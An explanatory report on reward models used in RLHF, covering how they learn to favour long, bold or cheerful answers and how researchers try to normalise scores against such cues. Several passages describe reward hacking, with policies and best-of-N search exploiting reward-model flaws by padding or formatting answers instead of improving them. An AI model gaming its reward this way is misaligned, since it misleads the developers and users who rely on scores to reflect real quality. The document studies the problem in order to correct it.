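# Normalising reward-model scores against answer length and writing style

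## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to normalise its score?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to reflect how good the answer is. Developers of language models need this number because much of what people ask the models to do has no exact check. For example, no program can settle which of two explanations of a sum is clearer, even though it can check the sum itself. People can usually say which explanation they prefer, and a network trained on many thousands of such choices can score more answers than any group of people could read. Developers then use the scores to train a language model or to pick among its answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

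In practice, an answer's score often rises with its length, bold text or tone as well as its quality. Normalising a reward model means removing such an influence from the score where it is an error.

### From votes to scores

A reward model is trained on human votes, each of which is one person's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI gathered votes for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 votes, and the training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which the team thought was high for such an open-ended task.

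With that much disagreement, a model of voting has to predict how likely each outcome is. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952, does so with one number per answer. It remains the basis of the most common kind of reward model according to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with a revision dated November 2026. Suppose each answer has a positive strength p, and the first answer's chance of winning is its share of the total, p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as p = e^r, so that the score r can take any value, gives

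P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, two points to 88%, and three points to 95%. The score difference equals the logarithm of the odds that the first answer wins.

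To build the scorer, developers usually start from a language model and put a small new layer on top of it, which outputs one value instead of a prediction of the next word. For each vote the network scores both answers, and training reduces the log-loss

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

If the winner scores two points higher than the loser, the loss is 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Each training step pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's, with a stronger push when the prediction was more wrong. The formula has no term for quality, so any property of the text that helps predict votes lowers the loss, whether or not it makes an answer better.

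A trained reward model predicts people's choices fairly well. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors whose votes were in the training data, and 69.6% of the choices of contractors whose votes were not. The contractors agreed with each other at roughly the same rate.

Everything later in this report relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption that all answers to a prompt can be placed on a single scale, but votes don't always fit one. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that they fit if and only if the log odds around every closed loop of answers (A against B, B against C, C against A) add up to zero. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, break this condition by more than sampling noise can explain. Training still produces scores, but they can rank answers oddly. Suppose 60% of voters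 prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best-fitting scores put B on top, although A wins both of its comparisons.

### What the votes leave open

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding five points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so votes cannot determine the overall level of the scores. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives this as the standard reason why the scores have no unique solution until the analyst adds a constraint, such as a fixed average.

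A reward model's scores can even be shifted by a different amount for each prompt without changing its predictions, because every vote compares answers to the same prompt. Adding five points to every answer about tax and subtracting two from every answer about gardening would leave every predicted vote unchanged. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a reward model as one network that joins many Bradley-Terry models, one for each prompt. If a gardening answer scores 3 and a tax answer scores 1, that doesn't show that the gardening answer is better. For convenience, OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward scores so that answers written by its contractors averaged zero.

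The votes determine the size of the gaps between scores. Doubling every score would change a predicted 73% preference for one answer to 88%, and the votes would show which prediction was closer.

### How the score steers a language model

The policy is the language model whose answers the reward model scores, either to train the policy or to select among its answers. The simplest way to use the score is best-of-N, which leaves the policy unchanged. One draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change the choice, as Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They also note that when N is large, the search tends to turn up answers that score highly because of a flaw in the reward model, a failure known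 as reward hacking. If the reward model overrates long answers, for example, a larger N gives more chances to draw a long answer with an inflated score.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that the policy does not wander off into text on which the reward model is unreliable. The objective is to maximise

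average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a prompt, y an answer from the policy π, and π₀ the starting model. The KL divergence measures drift: it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)). The number β sets the price of drift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, restate the known solution, which is the starting policy reweighted by the exponential of the score:

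π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities of all answers to a prompt add up to one. Adding a constant to the score of every answer to that prompt multiplies all the terms and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels out. So this shift, which can't be detected from votes, doesn't change the best policy either.

The scale of the reward matters when training a policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers alike can therefore produce different policies, even though best-of-N would select the same answers with either. A correction for best-of-N only has to put the answers in the right order, while in training the distances between their scores matter too.

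Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the votes, without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward for an answer is β · log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)), which is high when training has made the answer more probable than it was under the starting model.

### Taking a cue out of the score

A style cue is a surface property of an answer, such as its length, tone, or use of lists, bold text or emojis. It is a spurious cue if changing it alone changes the score but not the answer's quality. Normalising the score means removing the effect of a named spurious cue. A correction is a particular method of doing this, and it can work on the scores, the data or the training objective.

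Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, aim to estimate what the scores would be if the two answers were alike in the cue. In their example, about why leaves change colour in autumn, a long answer with bold text invents a special "autumn hormone", while a short plain one correctly explains the loss of chlorophyll. FsfairX, a publicly available reward model, scored the false answer −3.0312 and the true one −3.0468. That implies only a 50.4% probability that the false answer is preferred, but best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring answer, would have returned it. Their correction suppresses the parts of the network whose activity tracks length and formatting. It lowered the false answer's score to −3.1250, below the true answer's −3.0625.

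Many corrections amount to a subtraction. Lamparth and colleagues write the basic form as

corrected score = r(x, y) − g · φ(x, y),

where φ measures the cue, say the number of words, and g is the estimated number of points that the score gives for each unit of it.

Suppose a reward model gives a correct 120-word answer a score of 1.8 and a wrong 420-word answer to the same prompt a score of 2.4. Suppose also that length alone adds 0.3 points per 100 words.

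| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 120 words | 420 words |
| Original score | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Points due to length | 0.36 | 1.26 |
| Corrected score | 1.44 | 1.14 |
| Predicted chance of winning, before | 35% | 65% |
| Predicted chance of winning, after | 57% | 43% |

The correction turns a 0.6-point lead for the wrong answer into a 0.3-point lead for the right one, so best-of-N with these two candidates would now return the correct answer. In reinforcement learning the difference is larger than the percentages imply, because the solution above divides the gap by β. With β at 0.1, the original scores multiply the odds of the wrong answer against the correct one by e^6, or about 400. The corrected scores instead multiply the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by e^3, or about 20.

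The gap between the corrected scores is the same whether we count length from zero or from a typical value. If we count from 270 words, midway between the two answers' lengths, the correction adds 0.45 to the short answer's score and subtracts 0.45 from the long one's. The scores become 2.25 and 1.95, still 0.3 apart.

In this field, "normalisation" has an older and more common meaning, which is rescaling scores to a standard range or spread. Lambert uses "reward normalization" for rescaling scores to between 0 and 1, and "whitening" for giving them a mean of zero and a variance of one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, does something similar within each prompt. It takes several answers, subtracts their mean score from each score and divides by their standard deviation. Applied to the two invented answers, this turns 1.8 and 2.4 into −1 and +1, so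 the wrong answer still scores higher because of its length. Standardising keeps the answers to a prompt in the same order because it shifts and scales all their scores equally, whereas a length correction can change the order because it subtracts more from some answers than from others.

Hong and colleagues proposed a method that is closer to the older meaning of normalisation. It penalises the reward model during training when the scores in a batch do not sum to zero, which restrains extreme values. The method does not target a specific cue, so it is not normalisation in the sense used here, but it can still affect length. In one of their comparisons, policies trained on the resulting scores wrote answers 40% shorter.

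### Where the 0.3 comes from

The rate of 0.3 points per 100 words in the invented example is an assumption, and the result depends on it. At 0.1, the wrong answer would stay ahead, and the correct one would have a 43% chance of winning. At 0.2, the two would tie. At 0.6, the correct answer would have a 77% chance, but short answers would start to beat better, longer ones.

The votes alone do not determine the figure. Xing models the log odds of a vote as the true difference in quality, weighted by the voter's attention, plus a default lean unrelated to quality. If attention is even and the lean is steady, as with a general liking for a familiar format, then a score equal to weighted quality plus the lean reproduces the votes exactly. A score can therefore fit the data perfectly and still reward length. Xing also proves that any set of quality values can match a given set of vote probabilities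 if one can choose the leans freely.

Fitting a line through scores and word counts doesn't isolate the effect of length either. Long answers may score higher partly because they contain more of what the reader needed, and the slope of the line combines that with any effect of length itself. Lamparth and colleagues likewise say that g, in their own formula, describes an association on a chosen set of answers, and that its value will generally differ on another set. Isolating the effect of length requires information from outside the votes, such as edits that change an answer's length but not its content, or judgements from people who have checked the content.

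## Why do models trained on human votes come to reward length and style?

People choosing between two answers tend to pick the longer, more heavily formatted and more cheerful one. Reward models trained on those choices learn the same tendency, often more strongly. The best-known measurements of this tendency in human voters come from Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site later renamed LMArena and now called Arena.

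### How strongly style goes with winning

Arena ranks chatbots with the Bradley-Terry model. Each chatbot gets a single strength, whereas a reward model gives every answer its own score. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, added style to the calculation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) sets out the new rule, which in simplified notation is

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ · z).

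Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two chatbots, z lists the style differences between their answers, and γ the weights on those differences. The regression estimates strengths and weights together. LMSYS used four features: length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, it divided the difference between the answers by their total, (A − B)/(A + B), then normalised the result so that the weights could be compared. The same 20-token gap therefore counts for more between short answers. Before normalisation, it is −0.33 for 20 tokens against 40 and −0.02 for 500 against 520.

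In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) added the number of emojis and the tone of the chatbot's replies. A Google model sorted the tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive.

| Feature | Weight, 2024 | Weight with length left out, 2024 | Weight with emojis and tone added, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
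| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | – | – | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | – | – | 0.029 |
| Neutral tone | – | – | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | – | – | −0.043 |

Length has about eight times the weight of headers. If the normalised differences have a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56% of the time when the chatbots are equally strong. An answer with the same lead in headers wins 50.7% of the time. Emojis make almost no difference once the regression includes the other features.

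The weight on lists more than tripled when LMSYS left length out of its analysis. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so part of that weight reflected length. The weight on each cue depends on which other cues the analyst includes.

Controlling for style changed some chatbots' ranks substantially. In the 2024 ranking, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. In the 2025 version, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes LMArena as saying that the experimental Maverick was customised "to optimize for human preference".

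Voters on other platforms also tend to choose longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on votes that people are asked to cast during their own conversations, comparing their current chatbot's next answer with another chatbot's. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These raw rates also reflect any difference in quality between wordy and terse chatbots.

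Showdown's regression controls for length, the number of formatting elements and loading time. Controlling for length alone dropped Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th place to 10th. Controlling for formatting alone raised OpenAI's o3 from 9th to 5th, because o3 often returned plain text through the interface Scale AI used.

These regressions, like a line fitted through scores and word counts, don't isolate the effect of style, because a chatbot's longer answers may also be its better ones. LMSYS gives the example of working through a problem step by step, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The group called its analysis observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

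Arena has kept the method and extended it. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package behind the ranking, includes an example of the style-controlled version. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators added two terms in May 2026 for votes cast in the middle of ordinary chats. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left of the screen. The other corrects for an advantage for chatbots made by the same organisation as the chatbot that wrote the earlier replies. The preference for the left is the clearest case of votes reflecting something other than the answers, since position has no bearing on quality.

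### Why people lean this way

Checking an answer takes work, but people can see its length, layout and tone at a glance. In Xing's model of voting, a voter who pays less attention gives less weight to quality, while their default bias stays the same. Hurried votes therefore depend more on style.

This account fits earlier work by Wu and Aji, cited in *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), in which answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Readers can't spot a factual error unless they know the subject or look it up, but anyone can see that an answer is short. Arena's operators have since acted on the same concern. In July 2026 they launched a ranking that takes account of factual accuracy as well as votes, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*.

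People may also read signs of effort as signs of quality. In Showdown, answers that took longer to load won more often. Scale AI suggests that users associate the wait with a more thorough answer, but allows that a factor missing from its regression could explain the pattern. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from 2nd place to 7th in the ranking.

Tone has its own effect on votes, though a smaller one than length. In the data of Chen and colleagues, very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me", and vote for the chatbot that delivers it. In the Arena votes that Zhang and colleagues examined, an affirmative tone was slightly more common among winning answers (7.3%)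 than losing ones (6.5%).

### The imbalance in the training data

The preference for longer answers carries over into the datasets that developers use to train reward models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that always guessing that people preferred the longer answer was right for 56 to 63% of the pairs in the open datasets they examined, compared with 50% for random guessing. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 widely used preference datasets. In about 50,000 Arena votes, Zhang and colleagues found that winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160.

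Length doesn't strongly predict votes in every dataset. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, studied HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of votes on helpfulness and harmlessness. They gave reward models the length of each answer and three other measured features, and found that each feature had only a weak effect by itself. One possible reason for length's weak effect is that the dataset includes many harmful requests, for which a short refusal can be the better answer.

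### How an imbalance becomes part of the score

Take 1,000 votes on pairs of equally good answers, and suppose that the longer answer won 600 of them. Let the reward model give the longer answer a lead of w points. The average loss is then

−0.6 · log σ(w) − 0.4 · log σ(−w).

With 600 votes against 400, the loss is lowest where σ(w) = 0.6, which gives w = ln(600/400) = 0.41. A million votes split in the same proportion give the same estimate, but the 95% confidence interval narrows from 0.28–0.53 to 0.401–0.409.

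In real data the answers also differ in quality. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, work out what happens then. They study DPO for a policy whose implicit reward is a weighted sum of features. Some of the features determine quality and the others are spurious cues. Training then amounts to logistic regression on the differences between winner and loser, and so does training a reward model whose score has the same form. When the score differences are small, the logistic function is nearly a straight line, and the best weights have an exact formula. For a reward model with one measure of quality and one cue, it reduces to

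weight on the cue = K · (m_c − b · m_q).

Here m_c is how much the winner exceeds the loser in the cue on average, and m_q is the same average for quality. The slope b is the extra amount of the cue that goes with one extra unit of quality, and K is a positive constant that depends on how much the answers vary. In the example above, being longer counts as +1 and being shorter as −1, so m_c is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The answers are equally good, so the second term is zero. With K equal to 2, the formula gives 0.40, close to the exact 0.41.

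Moya and colleagues use the general version of this formula to identify two possible causes. The cue may predict the winner directly, so m_c isn't zero, which they call mean spurious bias. Or the cue may be correlated with real quality, so b isn't zero, which they call correlation leakage. Either is generally enough to give the cue some weight.

The subtracted term, b · m_q, matters for the second cause. It is the extra length we would expect winners to have because they are better answers. If votes followed the Bradley-Terry rule on quality alone, and the model could measure quality perfectly, the two terms would cancel and length would get no weight, however strongly it was correlated with quality. A real reward model has to infer quality from the text and sometimes makes errors, so length helps it predict the vote.

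Suppose that every pair contains one correct answer, that voters always choose it regardless of length, and that it is the longer answer in 700 of 1,000 pairs. A reward model that couldn't recognise correct answers at all would still put a weight of ln(700/300) = 0.85 on being longer.

Now suppose that the model identifies the correct answer 90% of the time, and that its mistakes are unrelated to length. The best-fitting weight on its own verdict is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and the weight on length is still 0.85, because length still helps predict which verdicts are wrong. At 90% accuracy, the verdict outweighs length whenever the two conflict, but length would outweigh the verdict on a subject where the model was right less than 70% of the time. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) describe cues like length as inheriting the predictive signal of the real differences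 they accompany.

More data of the same kind removes neither cause. Moya and colleagues split a trained model's shortfall on new data into two parts. One comes from the limited sample and shrinks as the sample grows. The other comes from a change in how the cues relate to the votes, and more votes do not reduce it. The weight on the cue would do no harm if that relation never changed, but training a policy changes it, because the policy can make its answers longer without making them better.

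Their experiments show the same pattern on made-up data. In one, a language model learned to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details such as lobby size and number of employees correlated with quality in the training data. The model chose correctly 92% of the time while that correlation held, 74% when the researchers removed it and 64% when they reversed it. In another experiment, a small neural network stayed at about 25% accuracy on reversed data even with more training pairs. Adding pairs of equally good options with randomly assigned winners helped in both experiments, but that changes the kind of data as well as the amount. The formula holds only for weighted sums and small score differences, so for large networks it offers an explanation of the effect's direction but no estimate of its size.

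### How training amplifies a small lean

In the example with 600 votes out of 1,000, the reward model accurately predicts that the longer answer has a 60% chance of being preferred. But it always scores that answer higher, so best-of-N with those two candidates would return it every time, although 40% of voters preferred the other. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.41 points multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A policy that used to write the two answers equally often would write the longer one 98% of the time.

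Singhal and colleagues saw this kind of amplification in 2023. The datasets favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length, even though the models did not predict votes very accurately. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm did little to stop length from dominating, so the team looked for the cause in the reward models.

The same step is visible for formatting in FsfairX, the public reward model from the example about autumn leaves. It was trained on 700,000 pairs with labels from a mixture of sources. Zhang and colleagues counted how often six patterns appeared in the preferred and rejected answers. They then took 200 answers with each pattern, removed only the pattern, and compared the scores of the two versions. The middle column below is derived from their counts.

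| Pattern | Share of answers with the pattern that won, training data | Share of pairs in which FsfairX scored the version with the pattern higher |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 58% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 58% | 68.5% |
| Links | 53% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 52% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 49% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 45% | 15% |

All six of the reward model's preferences run in the same direction as those in the data, and all are larger. The last column shows how often each pattern raised the score, not by how much, so a tiny but consistent bonus for bold text would produce a figure near 100%. Not every model in the study matched its training data. Zephyr, a language model trained with DPO, favoured exclamation marks in 72% of pairs, although they were slightly less common among the preferred answers in its data. Some newer reward models also penalise length instead of favouring it.

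Zhang and colleagues tested the causal link directly by adding biased examples to training data. They started with 71,600 pairs of answers whose quality ratings were clearly different, and removed every example that contained the pattern under study. A reward model trained on the rest scored the version with a list higher in 51% of pairs, close to an even split. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it. Adding 0.14% of such data, at most about 100 pairs, raised the figure to 71.5%. Adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%, and 1.4% raised it to 79.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%.

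So few examples had such a large effect partly because of the experiment's design. In the added pairs, only the list could predict the winner, and lists had been removed from the other data, so nothing there contradicted the pattern. The same 100 pairs would probably have less effect in an ordinary dataset, where lists appear in both winning and losing answers. Before any bold-text examples were implanted, the reward model favoured bold text in 57.5% of pairs even though its training data contained none, so deleting the examples had not made it neutral.

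The reward models passed this preference on to the policies trained with them. Zhang and colleagues used four of these reward models to label answers written by Llama 3 8B, a small open language model that already used a lot of bold text and lists. After DPO training on those labels, all four policies used more of both, including the one whose reward model had been trained without implanted data.

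### When the voter is another AI model

Many preference datasets contain choices made by language models, because these are cheaper than human votes. These AI judges have their own biases. Zhang and colleagues compared the Arena votes with about 170,000 GPT-4 verdicts from AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares other models' answers with its own. Winning answers were 20% longer than losing ones when people voted and 36% longer when GPT-4 did.

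The study concludes that GPT-4 likes most formatting more than people do, but its counts only partly support that. Answers with bold text won 63% of the time among people and 72% with GPT-4. Answers with lists won 55% of the time with both, and those with exclamation marks won slightly more often among people (54%) than with GPT-4 (52%). The prompts and answers also differed between the two datasets, so some of the gap may come from which models wrote the answers. If the better models in AlpacaEval also used more bold text, GPT-4 could have favoured their answers for the content.

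GPT-4's preference for formatting is much clearer when the content is fixed. On the pairs that differed in only one formatting pattern, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of cases, the version with emojis in 87% and the version with a list in 76%. No people voted on those pairs, so the results don't show how much stronger these strong preferences are than a person's.

The judging criteria may also matter. In UltraFeedback, a dataset also labelled by GPT-4, the judge rates each answer separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average wins. Winning answers were only 13% longer than losing ones, and answers with bold text won 55% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the specific criteria reduce the influence of format on the verdict.

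Because of such differences, Lamparth and colleagues use separate test sets for human-labelled and AI-labelled answers when they define a reward model's reliance on a cue. A correction estimated from GPT-4's verdicts could subtract too much for bold text if the aim is to match human choices.

Since July 2026, Arena has offered AutoEval, which ranks chatbots using a reward model trained on millions of the site's votes. The model scores two answers to a real user's prompt and converts the difference into a probability, which Arena says replaces a human vote in the usual ranking calculation. Any bias towards length that the model has learned from Arena's visitors can therefore affect the ranking of chatbots those visitors have never compared.

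## When is a preference for longer or formatted answers a mistake?

A reward model may be right to score longer answers higher, because a longer answer often gives the reader more information. Before correcting a score, developers have to decide how the score should depend on length and formatting. Researchers have proposed different targets, which conflict in ordinary cases, such as a proof that needs all its steps.

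### Length and information

Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide the perceived quality of an answer into two parts. Desirability, the chance that a judge accepts the answer, depends on things like correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, but not on length. Information mass, the amount of information in the answer, usually grows with length. They estimate information mass with entropy, a statistical measure that doesn't rise when a text merely repeats itself. They assume that perceived quality rises with the sum of the two.

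In one experiment, GPT-4 answered the 805 AlpacaEval prompts normally, then again under instructions meant to change either the amount of information or another aspect of the answer, but not both. GPT-4 also judged each new answer against the normal one. Repeating the same answer three times tripled its length but lowered its win rate below 50%. Long answers full of broad, unrelated detail did much worse than normal ones, although they contained a similar amount of information. Longer answers won only when they added information: detailed answers beat normal ones, and normal ones beat concise ones.

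People also preferred detail. The last column below shows AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to remove the effect of length from GPT-4's judgments.

| Instruction | Human win rate against the standard answer | Human win rate against an answer of similar length | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 11% | 30% | 35% |
| Be detailed | 62% | 56% | 54% |
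| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 67% | 59% | 49% |

For all three instructions, the length-controlled rate is closer to the middle column, as it should be if it removes the effect of length. Hu and colleagues conclude that the rate is unreliable by comparing the last column with the first. Concise answers lost less often against rivals of similar length, so much of their disadvantage was associated with length. The table can't show whether voters marked them down for leaving out information or just for being shorter.

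The study also scored the concise, normal and detailed answers with ten reward models. On average, each model scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. The paper presents this as length bias, but people also preferred the detailed answers, so at least part of the difference in scores may be deserved.

Information mass is an imperfect guide to quality because it counts information the reader didn't want. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 chose a very long discussion, while people chose a shorter answer.

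### Prompts where the longer answer won

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that the right length depends on the question. They suggest that people who write "Explain to me like I'm five" usually want a fuller answer, and call such prompts length-sensitive. They call questions such as what makes garlic taste hot length-neutral, because the person asking wants the point quickly.

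Two corrections that suppress length on every prompt have been tested using WebGPT, a dataset of about 19,600 human comparisons of answers to general questions. One balances the training pairs by length. The other, ODIN, gives the network separate outputs for quality and length, and discards the length output.

| Reward model | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Errors on length-neutral pairs | Overall accuracy |
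|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 19% | 64% | 62% |
| Length-balanced data | 44% | 37% | 59% |
| ODIN | 45% | 39% | 58% |

Both corrections more than doubled the error rate on length-sensitive pairs. The team's own method, which weights length according to the prompt, had a 30% error rate on those pairs.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers labelled a pair length-sensitive if the longer answer won and length-neutral if the shorter one did, instead of sorting the prompts by what the user wanted. A program that always picked the longer answer would therefore get every pair in the first group right and every pair in the second wrong.

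Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found a similar pattern with their correction and counted it as a success. With one base model, accuracy fell from 81% to 74% where the longer answer was preferred and rose from 57% to 66% where the shorter one was. Overall accuracy stayed near 70%. They argue that part of the uncorrected model's 81% came simply from favouring length.

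Suppose a reward model scores the better answer higher 65% of the time, regardless of length. Its error rate is then 35% both where voters preferred the longer answer and where they preferred the shorter one. Adding a bonus for length lowers the error rate in the first group and raises it in the second, without making the model any better at measuring quality. So when a score stops using length, we would expect the first group's error rate to climb from 19% towards the second group's, whether or not length deserved credit. The drop of three to four points in overall accuracy is harder to dismiss. But if voters sometimes choose a long answer for no good reason, a score that ignores length will predict their votes less accurately and may still be a better measure of quality.

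Bu and colleagues have better evidence from another dataset, where they grouped posts by Reddit forum instead of by which answer won. The correlation between people's ratings and answer length differed between forums on academia, cooking, baking and law. This supports the idea that the value of length depends on the subject, though readers of some forums may just be more easily impressed by long answers.

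### Three targets for a correction

The simplest target is zero overall correlation between scores and length, which requires only scores and word counts to check. Perfectly accurate scores would often miss this target, because better answers are often longer. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 points per 100 words on every prompt, and that longer proofs deserve this increase but extra words add no value on simple questions. Subtracting 0.3 points per 100 words everywhere corrects the scores on simple questions, but a complete 600-word proof wrongly loses 1.2 points relative to a 200-word sketch. A correlation of zero can also hide errors that cancel out, such as a bonus for length on some prompts and a penalty on others. Zhao and colleagues, whose method pushes the correlation towards zero, say it remains an open question whether people's preferences are entirely independent of length.

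Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, have a narrower aim. They want length to make no difference to the score when correctness is fixed, so that wordiness alone never makes a reward model prefer a wrong answer. They used school maths problems, for which a program can check the result. A small language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the team kept one correct and one wrong solution, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model meets the target if it scores the correct solution above the wrong one equally often whether the correct solution is short or long.

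The length of the correct solution affected how often all five reward models in the study chose it. An older model did no better than chance when the correct solution was short, but usually chose it when it was long. Several newer models chose the correct solution less often when it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that such efforts can create the opposite bias.

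This target works best where correctness is most of what matters. It treats concise and padded correct solutions as equally good, although most readers would prefer the concise one. A small deduction for padding would break the rule but do little harm as long as padded correct answers still score higher than wrong ones. The team notes that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure on open-ended questions.

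Lamparth and colleagues give the most general definition. It starts from a stated set of answers and a stated list of features, such as length, confidence and flattery. Length is spurious on that set if, once the prompt and all the other features are known, it adds nothing to the prediction of true quality:

E[quality | prompt, other features, length] = E[quality | prompt, other features].

Here E means the expected value. If the two sides are equal, a correction should remove the score's dependence on length. If they differ, length is relevant to quality.

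The result depends on which features are listed. If none of them measures how much an answer tells the reader, length will act as a proxy for that and count as relevant, so padded answers may keep their bonus. The definition also gives each feature a single label for all prompts. If tables help on a tenth of prompts and only decorate the rest, they count as relevant on the full set, and the definition doesn't treat their bonus on the other nine tenths as an error. The researchers acknowledge this problem for length, which can reflect thoroughness, hedging or flattery, and which their definition will usually class as relevant.

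The table applies the three targets to four cases, treating the use of a table in the same way as length.

| Case | No overall correlation | No effect when correctness is fixed | No dependence given the prompt and other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A padded answer | No bonus on average | No bonus, but no penalty either | No bonus if the list measures information; otherwise the bonus may stay |
| A request for one sentence | No rule for a single prompt | Wrong: a correct page scores the same as a correct sentence | Right: length can count on this prompt |
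| A proof that needs its steps | Wrong: full proofs lose part of their lead | Right only if "correct" covers the steps | Right: the steps keep their value |
| A table that is easier to read than prose | Wrong if writers mostly use tables where they help | Wrong: both versions score the same | Right here, but needless tables elsewhere may keep a bonus |

Lamparth and colleagues' definition handles these cases best, especially if developers apply it separately to different kinds of prompt. It is also the hardest to use, because it refers to true quality, which developers can't determine from the scores or the votes.

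### What votes cannot separate

In the earlier example, the longer answer won 600 of 1,000 votes. Perhaps the answers were equally good and voters favoured the longer one, or perhaps voters ignored length and the longer answer was usually better. The votes would be the same in both cases, and training on them can give the longer answer the same 0.41-point lead. A correction should remove that lead in the first case and keep it in the second.

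*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out conditions under which votes would show the effect of changing an answer. One is that the data must contain every combination of the features that influence voters. If complete answers are always long, voters never compare a short complete answer with a long incomplete one, so the effects of length and completeness cannot be separated. If complete answers are usually but not always long, the effects can be separated, but this takes far more data.

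Another condition is that the people who see one kind of answer do not differ systematically from those who see another. This can easily fail when voters write their own prompts, as they do on Arena. In the paper's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and prefer them because of their work. A reward model trained on everyone's votes could then learn that jargon is good in general. Assigning prompts to voters at random would break the link between who votes and what they see, although experts and other users would still want different things.

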